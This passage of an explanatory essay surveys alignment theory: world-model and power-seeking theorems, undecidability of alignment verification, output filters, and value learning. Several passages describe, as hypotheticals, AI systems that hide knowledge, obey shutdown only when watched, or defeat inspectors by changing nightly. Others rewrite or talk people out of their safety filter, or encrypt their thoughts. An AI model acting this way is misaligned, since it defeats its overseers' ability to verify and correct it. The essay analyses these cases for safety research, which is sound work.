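Pr(internal signal, given the leak) = Pr(internal signal)

for every possible leak. A spy who hears the leak then knows no more than before, and no amount of cleverness can change that. The engineer doesn't need to know who the spy is or what equipment the spy has.

A critic pointed out that this example is about keeping information from an enemy, so it is closer to containing a hostile AI than to building a friendly one. Nobody has found a definition of "trying to help" that holds up nearly as well. Wentworth's argument gives a reason to look for one, but little reason to expect that one exists.

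Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, tried to explain why the field looks strange to both mathematicians and scientists. It studies a real phenomenon, agents, but almost entirely with mathematics. Altair thinks this is possible because agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, just as a calculation is the same on paper and on a silicon chip. Alan Turing worked out much of the theory of computation in 1936, before anybody had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and Altair doubts that experiments helped him.

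Altair doesn't do experiments and finds it hard to imagine one that would help. Altair argues that chemists needed experiments because matter could have followed many different laws, whereas people already know the laws underlying AI, such as the mathematics of learning algorithms, and need to work out what follows from them. For example, they need to work out what fraction of AI systems with very different goals will end up seeking the same things, such as resources, as steps towards those goals. Powerful agents would be too dangerous to build as an experiment, and Altair thought in August 2025 that existing models didn't show this convergence.

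A defender of alignment research compared it to climate science. Most climate scientists want to reduce the harm from climate change, and they choose research problems partly for that reason. But day to day they study how the climate works, and nobody expects each paper to contain a plan for cutting emissions.

### The case against

The comparison with climate science also suggests the main objection. Climate scientists can check their models against the weather. If a theory of agents is never tested on a real agent, researchers could prove many theorems without finding out that they had started from the wrong definitions.

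One long reply to Altair made several versions of this complaint. It argues that people remember the abstract mathematics that later turned out to be useful, such as the geometry behind general relativity, and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation has a simple and elegant theory, but that may be unusual. Agency may be more like happiness or success in business, which nobody has managed to reduce to a few equations. Researchers can also already study humans, who pursue goals at least some of the time, and language models, which are easy to question. If a theory doesn't help us understand either, there is little reason to expect it to work on the first really dangerous AI.

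Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, expects the first human-made minds to be a mess, with no separate "goal" that the rest of the system serves. A theory of tidy, ideal agents might not describe them.

Defenders replied that Galileo, Einstein and Turing all made progress by thinking about idealised cases. The critic answered that physicists then tested Galileo's and Einstein's ideas, and would have dropped them if the tests had failed. This seems right, but it is a reason to test theories eventually, not to start with experiments. Altair's argument that present models can't help gets weaker as AI systems become better at pursuing long-term goals.

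Another complaint is that much of the theory would read the same if large language models didn't exist. In a talk in Tokyo about agent foundations, a speaker pointed out that the field had spent years on mathematics that was supposed to apply to any agent, so researchers should now be able to ask which theory of decision-making ChatGPT follows, or how Gemini revises its beliefs. The speaker had found very little work of this kind, and thought it would be interesting even if it failed.

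Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that might work like a human brain, takes the alternative approach in his *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI*. The plan is for one kind of algorithm, model-based reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system learns how the world works and another learns how good or bad each situation is. Developers would find the pattern of activity in the first part that represents "human flourishing", then set the second part to value it highly. Byrnes didn't know whether this would lead to a good future, but had no strong reason to think it wouldn't.

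The plan relies on a system with those two parts. A language model that only predicts text has no separate part that rates how good a situation is, so its developers would have to shape its goals another way. The dangers would also differ. A system that learns only by imitating people might copy their bad habits, while one that learns by trial and error might get a high score in a way no human would have thought of. On this view, even the problem a general solution is supposed to solve depends on the algorithm.

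But a specific plan can become obsolete, since developers may switch to another algorithm and AI systems may invent new ones. It also isn't always easy to prove things about a single system. One participant in these debates guessed that guaranteeing the safety of one model would be much easier than solving alignment for all possible models. Another replied that nobody knew how to guarantee the safety of one model either, since a model could in principle encrypt its own thoughts.

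Whether general theory is worth doing therefore depends largely on how much researchers can establish without knowing how a system works. Two theorems about very broad classes of agents give some idea of how much that is.

### What a capable agent must know

A world model is a description of how the environment responds to actions. Some AI systems learn one explicitly and use it to plan. Others, called "model-free", just learn what to do in each situation. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions model-free systems must also learn a world model, which engineers had long hoped they could avoid because modelling the world is hard.

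The conditions are about the environment and about what the agent can do, not about how it works inside:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in and has at least two actions to choose from.
- The agent accepts a goal as an input, then chooses its actions without any randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as "reach the door, push it, and see it open", or a choice between several such sequences.
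- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof works by offering the agent choices and watching what it does. Imagine a warehouse robot and a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. We want to find out what the robot "knows" about the door without looking inside the robot, so we give it this goal:

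*Either press the red button, and then have the door open on at most k of your next ten pushes; or press the blue button, and then have it open on more than k of them.*

The robot has to choose a button before it starts pushing, so it should choose the button for the more likely result. When *k* is 6, the door has about a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect robot presses blue. When *k* is 7, the door has about a 62% chance of opening seven times or fewer, so the robot presses red. If we try every value of *k* and see the robot switch to red at 7, we can estimate that the door opens on about seven pushes out of ten.

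We can repeat this for every state, action and result, and so reconstruct the rules of the whole environment. If *P* is the true probability of a result and *P̂* is our estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

Each push takes two steps of the goal and the button takes one, so a goal with ten pushes has 21 steps. With *δ* = 0.1, the error for the door is then guaranteed to be at most about 0.15. With 100 pushes, this limit falls to about 0.05. Goals with 100 pushes would let us estimate the probability to within about 0.15 even from a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one.

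The theorem guarantees little about rare events. Suppose that one push in 1,000 brings down the ceiling. For the robot with *δ* = 0.1 and goals of 100 pushes, the theorem only limits the error to about 0.003, three times the probability itself, so the robot could be completely ignorant of the danger. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about the environment.

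They tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's third condition. The procedure still recovered the world's rules with a low average error, which shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem may therefore be a reasonable guide to some agents that don't meet its conditions, although a 20-state world is a very small test.

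Altair leads a research group called Dovetail. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* quotes its mission as using "foundational mathematics research" to understand AI agents. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026), working at Dovetail, removed two of the conditions. The agent may now choose at random, as long as *δ* is less than one half. The limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to choose its button would always do at least half as well as the best robot, but we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

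The agent also no longer has to see which state it is in. Because the goals have no time limit, even a robot with no sensors can press a button and then wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It has to know about the door only when it chooses the button, and it may never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the robot had to hurry, and that it does fail if the goals are about what the robot observes rather than what really happens.

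Cifuentes also found much simpler questions that work for agents without randomness. A perfect robot would rather bet on the door opening three times in a row (a 34% chance) than on it failing once (30%), but would rather bet on one failure than on four openings in a row (24%). Those two choices alone show that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real system such as a language model that runs errands on the internet, because the internet is not a finite world with fixed rules, and nobody has measured how well the model pursues every goal of a given length. Still, the theorem makes it hard to believe that a system could be good at a wide range of long tasks while its behaviour carried no detailed information about their consequences.

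"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. A huge table listing the right button for every question would "contain" a world model, because an outsider could work out the door's probability from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

They hope that people could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. This would be valuable because the agents may understand parts of the world that their supervisors don't. But the procedure relies on the agent trying to achieve whatever goal it receives. A robot that wanted to hide something about the door could press the wrong button on purpose, which would break the third condition and make our estimate unreliable. The theorem covers a very wide range of designs, but alignment researchers are still trying to build agents that reliably pursue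 the goals they are given, as it assumes.

### Whether most goals lead to power

The other theorem is closer to the original worry that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Alex Turner and four colleagues published it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They tried to work out something like the fraction Altair asked about.

Suppose that a robot can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of three rooms, and that its reward depends only on which of these four outcomes it reaches. Any four different scores, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, each of which is a different reward function. Shutdown has the highest score in six of them and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so a robot that perfectly maximises its score will stay on in 18 cases out of 24. With 1,000 rooms, it would stay on in 1,000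 cases out of every 1,001.

Turner and colleagues define the "power" of a position as, roughly, the score an agent could get from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each outcome's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown is worth ½ on average, while a choice among three rooms is worth ¾. Staying on therefore gives the robot more power in this sense, whatever its actual reward function turns out to be.

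The general theorem replaces rooms with any long-run outcomes in a finite environment. If one action leaves open a copy of every outcome that another does, plus others, the first action is optimal for most reward functions. As in the robot example, "most" means that if we shuffle any reward function's scores among the outcomes in every possible way, at least half of the resulting functions favour the action with more options.

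The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent works, and the agent needn't be malicious or afraid of death. But the agent must be optimal, and the theorem counts every reward function equally. Developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling scores. They could deliberately pick one of the six that make the robot shut down, and the theorem wouldn't show that this was difficult. (In a complicated world it might be, but that needs a separate argument.)

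Turner later came to think that the theorem was a poor guide to real AI. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward does not usually become a trained system's goal. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, so the system may pick up various habits and aims that earned reward at the time, as the broom did when it learned to fill whatever was beside the hearth. Turner has written about daydreaming of retracting the 2021 paper, in case it misled people into thinking that optimal policies show what training will produce.

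Turner and his co-author Prasad Tadepalli also extended the theorem to agents that aren't optimal, requiring instead that somebody could redirect the agent towards different outcomes by changing its internal settings. For most settings, such an agent still ends up choosing from the larger set of outcomes. The extended theorem covers many more designs, but it is still about most possible settings and doesn't show which of them training will find.

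To find out whether a robot would let itself be shut down, researchers have to study how training shapes its behavior. If training produced goals more or less at random, the robot would stay on about three times in four. But if developers rewarded it for shutting down on request in thousands of varied situations, it might learn to do so reliably, or only when somebody was watching. Counting reward functions doesn't help to distinguish these two outcomes.

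## Does undecidability rule out a general test for alignment?

No test can correctly determine for every AI system whether it is aligned, even if "aligned" only means obeying one simple rule, such as shutting down on request. Developers who trained a robot to follow that rule therefore can't rely on a universal test to find out whether it will always shut down when asked, or only when somebody is watching.

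In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of a program's behaviour, meaning what the program outputs for each input. "Never prints the word *fire*" is such a property, but "has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not, because a long program and a short one can behave identically. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly report for every program whether it has the property.

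### A program that contradicts its verifier

The proof for alignment is short. Suppose that a program counts as aligned if it never prints "fire", and that somebody sells a verifier that supposedly classifies every program correctly. A programmer can then write a program called Contrary, which works like this:

1. It makes a copy of its own code.
2. It runs the verifier on that copy.
3. If the verifier answers "aligned", Contrary prints "fire". If the verifier answers "misaligned", Contrary prints "hello" and stops.

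Either answer is wrong. The verifier could avoid both mistakes by running for ever without answering, but then it doesn't classify every program.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use a similar program. The first step is possible because, as they point out, a program on an ordinary computer can copy the part of the memory that holds its code. The verifier is a program too, so Contrary can include all of it.

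Another proof doesn't need a program that examines itself. A program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and print "fire" if it found one that isn't the sum of two primes. It would break the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a verifier that was right about every program would settle the conjecture. Such a verifier would also settle whether any given program ever finishes, since a programmer could add "now print *fire*" to the end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that question for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

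These proofs show that no single algorithm can be right about every program, and Contrary defeats only the verifier it contains. Rice's theorem doesn't show that getting a correct answer about one finished system is impossible, or even difficult.

A sound verifier, which never approves a bad program, would have to reject Contrary or run forever. Contrary would then print "hello" or nothing, so the verifier would have failed to approve a harmless program. This mistake matters little, because nobody had a use for Contrary.

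### Containing an AI, or building it from safe parts

In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligent AI. Melo and colleagues describe the work as proving that no algorithm can decide, for every AI system, whether the system would harm people or whether anyone could contain it. Großmann takes the result to mean that no monitor can always tell whether a sufficiently flexible system's next action will cause harm.

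But a monitor doesn't have to predict harm exactly. A bank can hold every transfer above £10,000 until an employee approves it, without working out which transfers are fraudulent. In the same way, people could contain an AI by blocking every action they can't show to be harmless. The theorem implies they would sometimes block harmless actions. It doesn't show how often, and whether the contained AI would still be useful depends on that frequency.

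Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build provably aligned systems instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Developers would start with a few parts proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. For example, suppose the rule is that a program must never output a number above 10. If two parts obey the rule, a program that runs both and outputs the larger result obeys it too, but a program that adds the results might output 20. Developers who avoid addition can build an unlimited number of systems this way without having to check the finished ones.

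The plan also requires every system to halt, that is, to finish after a limited number of steps, because nobody can judge an answer that never comes. A standard neural network always halts, since it performs a fixed number of calculations. A program that runs a language model in a loop may not, but developers can add a counter that stops it. A version of the paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. According to the preprint, a guarantee of halting makes it possible in principle to find out whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make the system aligned.

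Their most practical proposal is a filter that uses a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The filter runs the AI and sends its output to the judge. If the judge accepts the output, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter sends a default output that the judge is known to accept. Every output that leaves the filter is therefore acceptable to the judge, however the AI works internally.

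This filter is a limited kind of universal converter. It takes any AI that halts and returns one that satisfies the judge and has the same abilities, except where the judge objects. If the rule only forbids certain outputs, the AI doesn't even have to halt, because producing no output can't break the rule. So a universal converter can exist for a rule even when no universal test can tell which AIs follow it. This is possible because the filter checks only what the AI is about to do now and doesn't have to predict what it might do on other inputs.

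*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims to prove that for any list of alignment techniques, some AI defeats all of them. This is false, because a technique that replaced every AI with a program that always gives the same safe answer would align them all, though the result would be useless. The proof fails because it constructs an AI that does the opposite of what each technique produces when applied to a different, harmless program. This doesn't determine what the technique produces when applied to the constructed AI itself.

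The filter makes three assumptions that are harder to satisfy.

Melo and colleagues assume a judge that always finishes and is always right, and they acknowledge that defining this judge is the main difficulty in practice. For a coding assistant, Rice's theorem is part of the problem, because the output is a program and the judge has to decide whether that program would do harm. A judge that always finishes would have to reject some harmless code or miss some harmful code.

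**Every input has an acceptable default.** A chatbot can usually say that it can't help, but an AI driving a car at 70 miles an hour may have no acceptable default, because braking, steering and doing nothing might all cause a crash.

A series of acceptable outputs can add up to unacceptable behaviour. For example, an agent could empty a bank account through a hundred small transfers that each look fine. According to the preprint, putting a filtered model in a loop can break the guarantee. Developers could have the judge consider the agent's whole history, but the judge would then need a reliable model of the world to predict where a sequence of actions leads.

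### Every finite machine, or just one?

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2*ᵐ* different states. If it receives no outside input and runs for more than 2*ᵐ* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. A verifier can therefore run the machine for 2*ᵐ* steps and see whether it ever prints "fire". Contrary can't defeat this verifier, because the verifier needs more memory than the machine has, enough to hold a copy of the machine and a step counter.

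Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that undecidability returns even if every machine is finite. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true of all finite collections of things. One such statement is "everybody has a manager", which is true of some offices and false of others.

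The proof turns a program into a statement about a grid with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. The statement describes how the program fills in the grid, starting with its input and ending when it halts. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if the program halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether any finite grid fits would solve the halting problem.

In Gumbau Mezquita's argument, the finite collections represent hardware configurations, and a safety certificate has to hold for all of them because a self-modifying AI might end up with any of them. But Gumbau Mezquita concedes that anyone can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe by searching through everything it could do. A developer about to release a system needs a verdict only on that system and perhaps its successors.

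Even a guarantee that covers machines of every size is sometimes possible. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, gives the example of a program that sorts lists. Computer scientists can prove that it works for lists of every length without testing them all. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no single algorithm settles every statement about all finite collections, but people can still prove particular ones. Similarly, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gumbau Mezquita also uses, implies that some true claims about safety have no proof in a given formal system, but it doesn't imply that the claim a developer cares about is one of them.

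### Can a guarantee survive self-modification?

A stronger objection is that a system *S* may turn itself into a new version, Φ(*S*), after somebody has checked it. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every *S* whether *S* and Φ(*S*) have the same status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. This is another instance of Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status when modified is also a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

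One of the theorem's conditions is that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Developers would want a way of modifying AI that never does this, and the theorem doesn't apply if they find one.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if people know that *S* is safe, no algorithm can decide whether Φ(*S*) will be safe, so only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. The paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer to every input, and Φ removes the program's answers to every input except 0. No modified program is safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. No algorithm can decide whether *S* was safe before the modification, but the conclusion assumes people already know that it was.

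A system can also keep changing and stay safe. Suppose a chatbot rewrites its stock of jokes every night, but all its messages pass through a fixed outer program that deletes the word "fire". The chatbot may behave differently every day forever, but no version will break the rule. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers allow only a fixed set of changes, which would reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement.

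The guarantee fails if the AI can rewrite the outer program or persuade somebody to remove it, because the proof then no longer describes the real system. Developers would need to secure the program against a very capable AI, or build an AI that is willing to leave it alone, which is part of the problem of corrigibility.

Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems gives a good reason not to rely on testing. Suppose that inspectors try inputs 0 to 10 on the tenth day, 0 to 11 on the eleventh, and so on. A system could change each night so that it behaves well on exactly the inputs they will try the next day and badly on all the others. It would pass every inspection without ever being safe. A similar system can defeat any inspectors who only watch its responses to a finite number of predictably chosen inputs.

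But inspectors can also read code. They don't need to test any messages to see that the outer program deletes "fire" from every one. The paper overlooks this when it argues that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, and that the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on forever. A simple program can check some properties of a much more complicated one if the complicated one is suitably designed.

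### Undecidable or merely expensive?

If an AI always halts and its input is *L* bits long, the question is decidable, because a verifier can try all 2ᴸ inputs and show each output to the judge. But as inputs get longer, this soon takes too long to be practical. A five-character message takes up 40 bits, so there are about a trillion possible messages, and a computer that checked a million a second would finish in 13 days. With ten characters, it would need 38 billion years.

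A faster method would have to avoid checking the inputs one by one. Agarwal argues that no verifier for neural networks can at once be sound, complete (approving every good network) and fast (with a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size).

For ordinary networks made of simple units called ReLUs, this follows from a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues, who showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is as hard as a large family of problems called NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no fast algorithm solves all of these problems. Agarwal's claim of undecidability applies only to designs that can run any program given enough memory, and Agarwal accepts in the paper's May 2026 revision that the language models people use are not like this.

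Agarwal has another theorem about verifiers that only try inputs and look at the outputs. They can't approve a network with certainty however many inputs they try, because it might misbehave on one they didn't. Like the theorem about inspectors, this one doesn't cover verifiers that read the network's weights.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, also argued that two networks could respond identically to every possible input and still differ in whether they were aligned. Its evidence was about systems that behave identically in training and differently later, like the broom that fills whatever is beside the hearth. But those systems do respond differently to some inputs, such as a moved cauldron. The revision drops this argument and relies on the other two.

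Yao proves the hardness by constructing an AI from a logical formula with *m* true-or-false variables. The AI acts safely on settings of the variables that make the formula true and unsafely on settings that make it false. It is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2*ᵐ* settings, and checking that is a famously hard problem. With 30 variables, the AI might fail on only one setting in about a billion.

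The paper also claims that tolerating some failures doesn't help, but its proof requires the tolerance to be smaller than 1/2*ᵐ*, which doesn't allow even a single bad setting. Larger tolerances can make checking much easier. For example, say the dental practice's appointment assistant may break a rule at most once in 10,000 messages. If its failure rate were higher, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 randomly chosen messages without a mistake. If it passed that test, the practice could be fairly confident that it met the limit, provided that the test messages resembled the real ones and the assistant didn't behave differently when tested. Yao replies that a powerful AI might search for the rare cases in which it could do damage, and that society will demand failure rates below one in a billion. That is a good reason not to rely on random tests for such an AI, but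 it doesn't prove that nobody can verify it.

All of these hardness results are about the worst case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) discusses a proof that, under a standard assumption, small random changes to the weights of hard networks do not in general make them easy to check. But the proof starts from networks designed to be hard to check, which developers don't have to use.

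How hard it is to verify a program also depends on the rule it must follow. Gumbau Mezquita uses chess as an example of a finite problem that nobody can solve by brute force, since there are about 10⁴⁴ positions. If the programmer makes a chess program choose from a list of legal moves, it is easy to prove that it always plays a legal move, but proving that it always plays the best one might well be hopeless.

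### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some claims about how much computation verification requires relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned out to be false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* switches to meet a list of conditions that each involve at most three switches. It held that the time needed to solve the worst cases grows exponentially with *n*. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gave an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, with a computer-checked proof. OpenAI had announced its own refutation the day before.

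This doesn't affect Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem or the argument with Contrary, which assume nothing about running times. The trilemma for ReLU networks and Yao's result depend only on P ≠ NP, which remains open.

It does affect *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* by Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025). A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a simple formula in each, so a verifier can work through the regions one at a time. Froese and colleagues showed that this method was essentially the best possible if the hypothesis was true. Their proof that the problem is NP-hard still stands, but there is no longer the same reason to think the region-by-region method is the best. The limits on running time in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) relied on the hypothesis and a stronger version of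 it, so they have lost their support too.

Gumbau Mezquita claims that some safety checks on finite systems have no sub-exponential method, assuming only that P ≠ PSPACE. This was already a mistake before October, because that assumption rules out running times that grow like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, but not 2^√*n*, which grows faster than any fixed power and more slowly than an exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have supported the claim then, but the claim now needs other support.

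None of this gives developers a faster verifier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one.

### Verifiers that reject what they can't prove

Programmers have handled undecidability for decades by giving up completeness. A type checker reads a program before it runs and looks for mistakes such as adding a number to a word. Suppose a program contains the instruction "if 1 = 1, add 2 and 3; otherwise, add 2 and *cat*". The program would never reach the bad addition, but a typical type checker rejects it anyway, because the checker doesn't work out which instructions will run. A sound type checker never accepts a program that would make this kind of mistake. When it rejects a harmless program, the programmer rewrites the program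 in a form that the checker accepts.

Some verifiers for neural networks work similarly. One method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could have. For example, a network might take a number *x* between 0.5 and 1, copy it into two units, subtract one copy from the other and add 0.6. The output is always 0.6, so the network satisfies the rule that the output must be at least 0.5. But the method records only that each copy is between 0.5 and 1. Based on those ranges alone, the difference could be as low as −0.5 and the output as low as 0.1, so the method doesn't approve the network.

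The verifier can do better by dividing the range of *x* into five pieces, each 0.1 wide. The two copies can then differ by at most 0.1 within a piece, so the output is at least 0.5 in every piece and the verifier can approve the network. But dividing each input into five gives 25 pieces for a network with two inputs, and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ for a network with 100.

Agarwal tried interval bound propagation on a small trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method could certify boxes covering up to 49% of this square of inputs, but for the whole square it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. This is a fair example of a verifier becoming less useful as its task grows, but it doesn't illustrate the theorem about trying inputs, because the method uses the network's weights. The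 network also had only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere in the square, in which case failing to certify the whole square would be correct.

The share of inputs that a sound verifier approves can depend heavily on the kind of input. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a certificate that guarantees a limit on how much small edits to a text can affect part of a language model system. The certificate is valid whenever a certain inequality holds, which in tests it did for only 20–30% of short adversarial queries but 98–100% of long paragraphs.

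A sound verifier can reject especially many good steps if it has to learn how to judge them. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies verifiers that learn from feedback to check steps of reasoning. Suppose a verifier starts with 1,024 candidate rules for judging a step, one of which is always right. If it follows the majority of the remaining candidates, it makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If it must never approve a bad step, it has to reject any step that even one remaining candidate rejects. For some sets of candidates, each mistake then eliminates only one, so the verifier can wrongly reject 1,023 good steps before it finds the right rule.

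Size is also an obstacle, since networks with more than a few million neurons were still a challenge for verification tools according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Developers can make networks easier to verify by designing for it, as programmers do when they write code that a type checker will accept. For example, Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds while training image classifiers, so that the same method could verify more of the finished networks' behaviour. Their rule was that small changes to a picture shouldn't change its label, which is much easier to write down than a rule against helping people commit crimes.

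## Can an AI learn what people want without assumptions about how they err?

A rule against helping people commit crimes is hard to write down, but developers might not have to write it if an AI could work out what people want by watching them. This is the hope behind inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well.

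This already works for some narrow jobs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

A universal value learner would infer what any person wanted, in any part of life, from a record of what they did. Nobody would first have to explain which of those actions were mistakes. People also disagree about values, but recovering even one person's goals is hard.

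### One equation with two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal anybody's goals. They split a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including their biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Together, the two produce a policy *π*, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation:

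*p*(*R*) = *π*

Armstrong and Mindermann simplify the learner's job by assuming that it already knows the person's policy *π* perfectly, so it can predict everything the person will do. It still has to find the reward function *R*. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores its reward function and always produces *π*. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any reward function.

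Suppose Nora, a chess player, leaves her queen where a distant bishop can take it, and loses it. An AI meant to help her in the next game could explain her move in several ways.

| Reading | What Nora wants | How she chooses moves | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | To lose her queen | Well | Show her quicker ways to lose it |
| Fallible | To win | Fairly well, but she overlooks distant bishops | Warn her about the bishop |
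| Anti-rational | To lose the game | So badly that most of her moves help her to win | Suggest worse moves |
| Indifferent | Nothing | From habit | It doesn't matter |

More games would rule out some explanations. On the rational reading, Nora will give away her queen again at the first opportunity. On the fallible reading, she will protect it from an adjacent pawn but lose it to another distant bishop. A hundred games that fit the fallible reading would be strong evidence against the rational one, but they may not settle what she wants.

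But the anti-rational reading predicts the same moves. On this reading, Nora is trying to lose but nearly always chooses moves that help her win, and losing her queen was a rare success. Let −*p* be the planner that works like the fallible planner *p* but plans for the negative of whatever reward function it is given. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so the two readings make the same predictions in every position.

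The AI can also still interpret Nora as rational if it makes that interpretation more complicated. Perhaps she wants to make exactly the moves she makes. Her reward function gives one point for each of those moves and nothing for any other, so she has a perfect score.

Asking Nora what she wants doesn't help, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret. If she says she wants to win, the anti-rational reading is that she wanted to tell the truth and, as usual, did the opposite. Most people would rightly find this reading absurd, but they would be relying on an assumption about people, since nothing Nora did contradicts the reading.

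An AI that guesses wrongly could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about "regret", which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would. Whatever policy the AI follows on Nora's behalf, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible for any policy and any reward function. Her behaviour fits every reward function, so observing her can't rule that one out.

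### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists often prefer the simplest of the theories that fit the same data, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

A programmer can start with the shortest program that specifies a planner and a reward function that together produce Nora's moves. Running it gives her policy, and a few more lines can describe that policy as a habit and set her reward function to zero. The program for the indifferent reading, on which Nora wants nothing, is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation, whatever that is. The same method works for the reading on which Nora wants to make exactly the moves she makes.

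Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few extra symbols. In the standard mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's initial probability. Suppose the fallible reading is three bits shorter than the anti-rational one. If the AI considers only these two, it starts by assigning a one-in-nine chance that Nora wants to lose. Both readings predict the same moves, so that probability will be the same after a million games.

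Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct explanation is much more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to specify what counts as a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The correct explanation must count this as a bias, but not count paying more for better chocolate as one.

This part is only a conjecture, as they acknowledge. One critic replied that the correct explanation might be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, and the empty explanations would then be slightly longer. The critic also thought that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept, because a law that lists everything that happens would also "explain" the universe.

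The objection seems right about the conjecture, but it doesn't make the universal value learner work. The reversed explanation is still nearly as short as the correct one. Also, a brain may have no separate parts for a planner and a reward function, so the simplest account of how it works might not mention goals at all. Someone who only wanted to predict Nora's next move could ignore this, but someone who wants to help her needs to know which of her habits to respect and which to correct.

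People make such judgements about each other all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI would also need assumptions of this kind to make these judgements.

### How much does the AI have to assume?

The most common assumption is that people choose somewhat randomly but tend to choose what is better for them. In this model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to exp(*βQ*(*a*)), where *Q*(*a*) is the long-run reward the person can expect after taking the action and *β* ≥ 0 is how reliably they choose well.

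Suppose that Nora protects her queen from nearby pawns 90% of the time. Then

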